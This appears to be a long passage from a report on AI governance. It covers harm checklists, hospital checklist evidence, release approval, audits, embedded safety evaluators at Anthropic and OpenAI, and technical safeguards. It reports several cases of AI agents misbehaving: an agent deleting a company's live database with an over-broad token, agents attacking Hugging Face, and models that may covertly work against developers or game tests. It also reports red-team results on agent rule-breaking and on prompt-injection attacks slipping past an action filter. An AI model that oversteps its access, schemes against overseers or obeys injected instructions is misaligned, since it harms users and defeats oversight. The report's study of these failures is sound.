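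Participants said that fairness work depended mostly on individuals who chose to take it up, and that doing so sometimes hurt their careers. One felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the development process had no set point for raising concerns. They hoped that an official checklist would make it normal to raise them. Another participant remembered this happening with accessibility for disabled people. Teams at first shipped products that had accessibility problems, but later they held such releases back. The study recorded opinions and didn't measure whether the checklist helped anyone find a harm.

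In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own work. Only three had used it before. Participants wanted to add items for their own fields, such as rules on patients' data, and to turn broad questions into tasks with deadlines. One liked the question about who would gain or lose power through a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "What's something actionable?"

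Adapting the list was itself useful. One data science manager's team discussed it at the start of each project. When someone later asked why a model included race, the team could point to that discussion, where they had agreed they needed the information to measure disparities. But participants often didn't know who should judge whether an item was complete, or who could halt a project over a bad answer. The same manager feared that people would "just do it as busywork" if a compliance officer imposed the list.

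*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper on involving staff who don't see responsible AI as their concern, describes an abundance of such forms, including a Microsoft template for reviews before deployment. Tests of them are much rarer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments.

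### Tools that suggest harms

Newer tools use language models to help developers think of harms. Farsight, for example, works inside the software people use to write and test prompts. It shows news reports of failures in similar products and suggests possible uses, the people they might affect and the harms those people might suffer. The developer can edit these suggestions or add to them.

*Farsight* (2024) describes a test with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Without help, each spent up to ten minutes listing the harms an email summariser might cause. They then worked on a second product with one of three aids, assigned at random: the full tool, a lighter version, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling exercise with a list of harm types. Finally, they listed the harms an article summariser might cause, again without help.

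People who used the full tool listed an average of 2.42 more harms afterwards than at the start, and those who used the lighter version listed 3.00 more. Those who used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. Participants had mostly begun by thinking about technical faults, such as a wrong summary. With all three aids, more of them later began by thinking about who would use the product and in what situation.

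A longer list is not necessarily better. Seven raters, four of whom had worked on the paper, scored how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which aid the person had used. Neither average changed significantly. But the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so the study could easily have missed a real change. The researchers also could not compare the lists with harms that occurred, because the products were only exercises.

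*RiskRAG* (2025) tested a tool that writes risk reports for AI models, with 181 developers, designers and media professionals taking part across the design work and user studies. The reports were more specific and easier to act on than the usual risk sections in models' documentation, and people who read them chose models more cautiously. More cautious choices are closer to the result a company wants than a count of harms, although participants made these choices in a study rather than at work.

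*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches new products with cases from a set of 2,034 past incidents, using features such as the type of technology and where people use it. For a digital wallet, the tool picked out a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations, while a simpler search based on similar wording returned a dispute about an image generator's training data. In a user study, 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, drew up plans for assessing a product's risks and revised them after using the tool. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, and people who spend well over an hour on a plan may think it has improved regardless of the tool.

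Tools that draw on real incidents may help developers notice risks they commonly overlook. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared 2,863 risks that developers had described with 869 real incidents. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias. They wrote little about fraud and manipulation, which were common among the incidents and depend on how people choose to use a system. A questionnaire that developers fill in alone is likely to underreport the same risks.

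These studies mostly tested people working alone, whereas companies usually assess products in teams. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reviewed the existing tools and found that researchers had not compared them with teams brainstorming without them. A tool that fills in the form could make matters worse if it replaces the discussion in which colleagues come to understand a risk and take responsibility for it.

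### What happened in hospitals

Medicine has much better evidence, because hospitals perform the same procedures thousands of times and count the deaths. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues studied eight hospitals around the world that had adopted the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. Staff go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Most items confirm known steps, such as giving antibiotics and counting sponges, but team members also introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong.

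The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before staff began using the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients for whom staff missed at least one of six tracked safety steps fell from 66% to 43%.

Ontario provided a much larger test. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in nearly all operations. In a study published in 2014, David Urbach and colleagues examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

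Another well-known programme, in Michigan's intensive care units, aimed to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. Doctors had to follow a five-step checklist that included washing their hands and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the average infection rate across 103 units had fallen from 7.7 per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4 within 18 months. The checklist was only one part of the programme, which also gave each unit trained team leaders and a cart holding all the supplies, allowed nurses to stop a doctor who skipped a step, and regularly showed staff their own infection figures.

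England then repeated the programme in more than 200 intensive care units. The average infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 over 20 months, about as low as in Michigan. But groups of units received the training at different times, and infections did not fall faster after a group was trained. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, which the programme could not have caused.

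### Why the results differed

Many patient-safety experts blame poor implementation for the Ontario result. In an editorial published with the study, the leading patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that staff had probably not really used the checklist, even if their hospitals reported that they had. The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had local teams to introduce the checklist and collect data, whereas Ontario's hospitals mainly had a duty to report. Later results from South Carolina fit this explanation. Deaths after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but did not fall in the state's other hospitals. However, hospitals that volunteer for a programme and complete it may also be improving in other ways. Poor implementation can also be used to explain away any disappointing result unless someone independently observes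 how staff use the list.

The English results suggest that infections were already falling before the programme. Hospitals had already gone through several infection campaigns, and researchers who observed the units found that many staff thought they were already doing what the programme required. Without a comparison group, the programme would have appeared to cause the whole improvement. The same doubt applies to Michigan, which had no comparison group, although infections there fell so quickly that a gradual trend is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

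Study design also matters in surgery. The 2009 death rates are based on only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. Ontario's far more precise figures rule out a halving of deaths but are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, since their death rate before the checklist was lower than the rate in the 2009 study's eight hospitals after it.

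A trial in two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015, offers stronger causal evidence because Arvid Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical departments adopted the checklist. Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without it and 11.5% with it. A surgical checklist can prevent harm when staff use it properly, but Ontario's experience suggests that ordering staff to use one achieves much less.

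AI developers should expect less from checklists than surgeons do. A surgeon knows that antibiotics prevent infections, and the hospital learns within weeks whether a patient has one. A team building a hiring tool may not know which step would prevent a harm, and may never find out that the harm occurred.

### When to make a checklist compulsory

Caetano and colleagues advise organisations to consider making checklists mandatory before release. One argument for this is that busy teams drop optional steps. A product manager in the 2020 study said that the first things to go were "the ones that aren't official processes".

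But people can complete a form without thinking about it. Rao and colleagues collected 64,116 model descriptions from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish AI models. Each description had a section on risks. About 85% of these sections had no real content, and most of those still contained the template's request for details. Requiring publishers to write something would get rid of the unedited templates, but publishers could copy someone else's answer.

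The most sensible items to require are those whose answers can be checked, with the evidence attached. PocketOS could have checked whether any access token in its files allowed deletions, and whether it could restore its database from a copy stored elsewhere. Either check might have spared customers a weekend without bookings, and a colleague could have repeated it in minutes.

Open questions about harm need a different rule. An organisation can require a team to discuss them with someone who knows the people affected, and to record whether it will respond to each serious harm by changing the design, running a test, accepting the risk or stopping. Someone who can refuse a release should read that record. Teams should be free to adapt the questions, because the discussion matters more than the wording. When a team discovers a new harm and builds a test for it, the organisation can make that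 test compulsory for the next release. OpenAI now has tests for sycophancy, for instance, so its staff can simply confirm that someone has run them.

Managers can also check whether a questionnaire still works by counting the design changes and release delays it has led to. If 200 completed forms have led to none, either every product was harmless or people filled in the forms without looking for harms. To find out which, the organisation could give a team the original plans for an older product that later caused harm, without saying what went wrong, and see whether the questionnaire helps them find the problem.

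## Who should approve a release, and what do escalation and independent checks add?

A completed questionnaire can stop a harmful release only if someone with the power to block it reads the answers. Caetano and colleagues recommend making one person accountable for the system, supported by a specialist risk team and a governance committee with a written charter. They leave each organisation to decide which findings staff must report and how quickly someone must respond.

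### Following one concern

Suppose a bank plans 40 AI releases a month and its review committee has 20 hours to review them. If the committee reviewed them all equally, each would get half an hour. The bank could instead sort them by how badly they could hurt someone, how many people they affect and how easily staff could reverse them. Perhaps a colleague can approve 34 minor changes and the risk team can review four others, leaving the committee ten hours for each of the remaining two. Teams in a hurry may be tempted to call their own work minor, so the risk team should recheck a sample of the releases labelled minor. A few lines of instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler, so the sorting also has to cover changes to prompts and settings.

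The charter lists the committee's members, the releases that need its approval and the evidence a team must bring, and it gives the chair the power to refuse a release. The lending manager is still accountable for the outcome. Otherwise, the manager could stop worrying once the committee approved a release, and each committee member could assume the others had looked closely.

On Monday an analyst testing an update to the lending model notices that the refusal rate for applicants over 65 has risen from 20% to 31%. The release is due on Thursday. The bank's written triggers for escalation include a rise of more than five percentage points for any age group, so the analyst doesn't have to judge whether the finding is serious enough to raise with the manager. Filing the report puts the release on hold. The manager has one working day to fix the problem or pass it to the committee, and if the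 manager does neither, the analyst can go directly to the committee's chair.

The manager passes it on, and the committee has two working days to decide. It learns that a new data source records wages but not pensions, and blocks the release until developers add pension income and repeat the test. If the committee had missed its deadline, the hold would have stayed in place. The manager can appeal to the chief executive, who may overrule the committee only in writing, with a copy to the board.

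The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update had no such trigger, so managers had to weigh vague doubts against good numbers. But a trigger can also cause false alarms. If the test includes only 50 applicants over 65 and their true refusal rate is still 20%, chance alone will produce a rise of more than five points about one time in five. With 1,000 applicants, that would almost never happen. The bank should therefore set a minimum sample size, because staff will learn to ignore an alarm that is often false.

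### Who can say no at the leading AI companies

The companies that develop the most capable models publish safety frameworks that specify who approves a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

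Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision on safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Anthropic now also publishes periodic Risk Reports.

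In these arrangements, executives can refuse a release, but they have the most to gain from approving one. Safety staff can advise against a release, and only the board or someone it controls can overrule the chief executive. The frameworks focus on severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, so a chatbot that flatters its users or a lending model that ignores pensions needs a separate approval process.

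Executives sometimes hold back a release. A written question in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), tabled on 30 November, refers to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister who answered did not discuss the pause. Even a confirmed pause would not show that the approval routine worked, because a worried chief executive can delay a model without one. A better test would be a case in which the chief executive wanted to release a model and someone else prevented it.

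### Does sign-off reduce failures?

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. DORA, a research programme now part of Google, surveys people who build and run software about how they work and how well their releases go. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board released changes less often, took longer to get them into use and recovered more slowly from failures. Their change failure rate, the share of changes that cause an outage or need urgent repair, was no lower. Teams whose changes were reviewed by colleagues, or that had no approval step, performed better. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not associated with performance.

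DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. This is partly because DORA ranked performance mainly by speed, and waiting for an approval board takes time. The finding on failures is more informative, because the board exists to prevent failures. A board that meets every fortnight may add risk, because teams save up changes and release them together, which makes a fault harder to find.

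These findings are correlations in survey answers. A firm may have created its board because its software kept failing, which would hide some of the board's benefit. A change failure also differs from a harmful decision. The health-risk score that passed over Black patients would have counted as a successful release, since it ran without interruption and did what its developers intended. DORA's results are therefore a good reason not to send routine code to a distant committee, but they are much weaker evidence on whether someone should question the purpose of a welfare system before it starts.

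The 2019 report also found that people who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to work in the highest-performing group. This supports writing down who approves what, even when the approver is a teammate.

In DORA's 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery and a 1.5% fall in its throughput. In the 2025 report, based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their releases were still less stable. DORA attributes this instability to AI increasing the volume of changes, which teams without good automated tests and fast feedback can't handle.

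### Why reviewers approve too readily

Human reviewers tend to trust a machine's output. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from earlier experiments that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often fail to notice bias. The policies can then do harm, because an agency may justify a flawed system by pointing to the official who signs off each decision. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt a system, and to open that evidence to public review.

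Later experiments support his concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. These gaps may somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions could have raised the higher figures.

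In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and ChatGPT's recommendations to 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the errors still misled doctors who had been trained.

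These people were judging single cases. A committee reviewing a release has more time and more people, but it usually sees a file prepared by the team that wants approval. It also gets little practice at refusing. If two releases in 100 are harmful, a committee that approves all of them will be right 98% of the time, and it may never learn about the two harmful ones.

Volume makes careful review even harder. Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more code changes, while review time rose by 91%. If reviewers can read 40 changes a day but receive 60, they will have 100 waiting after a five-day week. They can let the queue grow, skim, or limit how many changes their colleagues submit. Limiting submissions gives up some of the speed AI was supposed to provide, so managers have to choose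 it deliberately.

More careful reading by approvers would not catch every problem. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda describes two large outages in November 2026, neither linked to AI. Microsoft's online office services failed for about a day after a network change exposed a fault dormant since an earlier upgrade. The next day, a router replacement disrupted American air traffic control and stopped departures for more than four hours. The backup communications ran on the same network as the main ones. An approver might have found nothing wrong with the router work itself, but asking what would still function if it failed might have revealed the lack of an independent backup.

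### What audits and red teams find

An auditor can look for what a team left out of its submission to the approver. Caetano and colleagues say an independent technical audit can find flaws that the builders missed, reassure directors who can't inspect the system themselves, and bring in better methods from other organisations. A large firm can employ its own auditors, as in the third of the three lines of defence, and a smaller one can have its analysts take turns building systems and auditing one another's. But analysts may go easy on a friend, or on someone who will later audit them.

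A series of outside audits suggests that publicity helps. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three products made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, adding products from Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

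| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit greatly reduced their error rates within months. The other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates close to those the named companies started with. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use, and a lower error rate on those doesn't guarantee fair results elsewhere. Still, such large, fast improvements suggest that the companies could have found and fixed the problem earlier.

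Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for sex and race bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

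The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A firm with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an applicant can't tell which. An employer with bad results also has a reason to declare its tool exempt instead of publishing them. The law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that fails. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one likely breach, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 in the same group.

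Red-teaming can find failures that an audit of ordinary use would miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them (a little over 3%) made an agent break its rules. A low success rate offers little protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

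A red team that finds nothing may have been unskilled or short of time, so its report should record how many hours it spent and which attacks it tried. If it finds something, the approver needs a rule for what happens next. Otherwise the organisation can set the finding aside and release the system on schedule, much as Robodebt's officials set aside their legal advice.

### Suppliers and the people affected

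Many organisations buy their AI and have no developers to question. Caetano and colleagues warn that buyers tend to feel that responsibility has passed to the seller. They give the example of a police force that buys a crime-prediction system. If the system learned from past arrests, it may send officers back to the districts where they had made most arrests, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions.

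Before buying, the force should ask what the system is intended for, which data the supplier tested it on, how it performs on different data, what its known biases are and when the supplier last updated the model. The answers are most useful when they lead to a test. For example, the force could ask for the system's predictions for a past year and compare them with calls from the public, which depend less on where officers patrol. The contract should say how the buyer reports a fault and how quickly the supplier must correct it. A buyer that can't get answers should treat that as a reason to refuse the system, since it will still be accountable for the results.

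People affected by a decision can provide another check if they see it, and the data behind it, before it takes effect. A loan applicant would immediately notice that an income of £3,000 had been entered as £300. This can catch wrong inputs, but it can't reveal that the rule itself is unfair. A patient in the health-risk programme could have confirmed that every item in the record was correct and still received too low a score.

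It also matters what happens when people don't reply. Robodebt gave people a chance to correct their income, but it could use averaging if they didn't supply evidence. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 provisional notices, 100 of them wrong, and 30% of the people with wrong notices reply. If silence counts as agreement, 70 wrong decisions take effect. For a serious decision, a member of staff should investigate when someone doesn't reply. That costs more, but without it the check works worst for people who are ill, have moved house or can't understand the letter.

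### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside researchers have tested advanced AI models for years, but they usually see little of how companies train the models or use them internally. Companies' participation is mostly voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

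Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), including the raw reasoning text the models write as they work. In September 2026, after details emerged of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

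Anthropic began working with a team from METR in October. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators can examine the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

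OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will test whether models covertly work against their developers (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The pilots' published terms differ considerably from Anthropic's.

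| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of internal risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, records and pre-approved staff | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence; what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
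| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Transluce can escalate disputes from a contact at OpenAI to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, or approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. Directors could therefore learn of a danger in an unreleased model, but the public would depend on them to act on it.

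Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who know of a problem from contacting Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

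Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo can at least explain publicly what it could not assess, so that readers can tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

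METR's work at Anthropic has already revealed a disagreement that might have stayed private in an internal review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A company that uses such a threshold to decide when to add precautions has an interest in concluding that its models haven't reached it.

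Evaluators who see more confidential information can reach better-informed conclusions, but they may have to withhold more of their reasons. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic made no redactions to a lighter review of another part of its Risk Report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That review relied only on the internal version of the report, and was done under earlier terms that would have let Anthropic veto it altogether.

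A British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted study. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the redacted material could help other developers move faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was no reason not to share the study with the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would let someone outside Anthropic and METR check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

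Access also doesn't give evaluators authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any powers it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a centre that hosts some of them. Bank examiners have a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR can publish an objection that may embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release.

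A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, whereas financial auditors can compare accounts with established rules. A model may score well on the available tests because its training taught it to game them. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that outsiders need to see the evidence to work out what good standards would be, which heavy redaction makes harder.

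### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes outside assessment and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, calls this a good start but notes that it creates no public authority with guaranteed access or the power to penalise a company that breaks its commitments.

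According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company that chooses an auditor before standards for the work exist could end up with a firm that lacks the skills to apply them. It can reduce that risk by appointing the auditor provisionally and settling the full scope of the work later.

The Accord also lets the companies choose who checks them. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less afraid of losing a client. Stopping a release over the chief executive's objection would still require a willing board or a law that gives someone else the power.

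## Which technical tools prevent failures or limit their damage?

An approver can refuse a release only over problems that someone has found. Software can look for more problems, block some dangerous actions and undo a bad release without waiting for a committee to meet. The table lists the main tools in roughly the order they apply to a new system.

| Tool | What it catches or limits | What it misses | Who must act |
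|---|---|---|---|
| Data and input checks | Missing, duplicated or impossible values | Well-formed data that gives a false picture | Data engineers, unless the software rejects bad input itself |
| Tests before release | Faults that someone thought to test for | Unforeseen faults, and those that appear only in real use | Whoever can refuse the release |
| Access limits | Actions outside the system's permissions | Harmful actions within them | Whoever grants the permissions |
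| Staged release | Faults common enough to show up in a small group | Rare faults and slow ones | The release team, unless rollback is automatic |
| Monitoring by user group | Faults that an overall average hides | Harm that nobody measures | The manager who owns the system |
| Automatic alarms | Sudden changes in a measured quantity | Changes too small to cross the limit | The engineer on call |
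| Rollback and backups | Further harm from a bad version; loss of data | Harm already done to people | Engineers with the authority to switch versions |

### Checking the data

Input checks are rules that software applies to data before a model uses it. A lender's software might reject an application with a negative income, or a file with twice the usual number of rows.

On 18 November 2025, an oversized file disrupted Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites (Cloudflare, 2025). One of the company's machine-learning models scores every request for the likelihood that a bot sent it. The model relies on a file of the traits it should consider, which software rebuilds every five minutes and sends to the whole network. A change to a database's permissions caused duplicate rows in the file, increasing the number of traits listed from about 60 to more than the limit of 200.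 The software that read the file crashed, and many websites showed error pages until engineers restored an older version about three hours later.

Some customers were still using an older version of Cloudflare's software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who blocked likely bots therefore also blocked real visitors. In a bank or a hospital, this kind of failure could be worse than a crash, because the system would keep making decisions without showing an error message.

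Cloudflare's software checked the size of the file but crashed when the file was too large. According to Cloudflare's account of the repairs, the software should now reject a file it can't read and keep using the previous one. If there is no usable earlier file, it lets the traffic through. That suits a website, but a lender would probably prefer to send applications to a loan officer until someone had fixed the data.

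These checks do not detect data that is well formed but misleading. The skewed sample that Cowgill and colleagues gave their engineers contained real people with plausible scores, so it would have passed any format check.

### Testing before release

A test finds only the kind of fault its author had in mind, which is why OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update missed sycophancy. Even a broad set of tests can miss an ordinary bug. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about the company's programming tool to three changes. One was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and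 trial use by Anthropic's staff.

Another change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic promised to run broad tests on every future change to the tool's prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

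Teams can test a new version under conditions closer to real use by running it "in shadow". It receives the same live inputs as the current version, and engineers record its outputs without using them. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on how companies build software around AI, lists this as a standard way to release models progressively. A bank could run a new lending model in shadow for a month and count the applicants whose outcome would change, while the current model still made the decisions. But shadow running can't reveal how people respond to a system, because users never see the new version's outputs. Engineers could record a chatbot's flattering replies, for example, but not how users would act on them.

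A failed test also protects nobody if the team can release the system anyway. A forcing function is a design that makes an unsafe step impossible instead of asking people to avoid it, like a microwave oven that can't run with its door open. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta has built into its release process. Every change to live code or settings must pass automatic health checks, which an engineer in a hurry can't skip.

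### Limiting what an agent can do

Access limits can also be forcing functions. If PocketOS's token had worked only for managing web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the live database.

Engineers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new capability. Asking the user to approve each action takes less preparation, but people who see many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's alternative is a model that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems.

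Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the company's filter with human approval. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks, and once in each session it replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while the filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

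Adding the testers' review to the filter would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that the filter let through.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users approve 97% of such requests, while they reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes before starting work. An organisation that wants people to use their judgement should therefore ask them about a few important choices and leave the routine ones to software.

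Anthropic was testing its own product, and an outside test of an earlier version gave a far worse result. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the filter let through 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones. The test used 128 versions of common maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service, and varied how precisely the user described them. The article is a second-hand summary of the test, and a language model did much of the labelling, with some human checks. Both results could still be right, because a plainly destructive command is easier to recognise than a clean-up that removes slightly more than the user intended.

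Attackers may also hide instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of 720 attempts succeeded with the filter on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without the filter, so it had very few successful attacks left to prevent. In a harder test by Apollo Research, the filter missed 12% of synthetic attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

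Some actions are dangerous enough that the filter should never approve them, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them anyway has to switch the filter off or run the command by hand.

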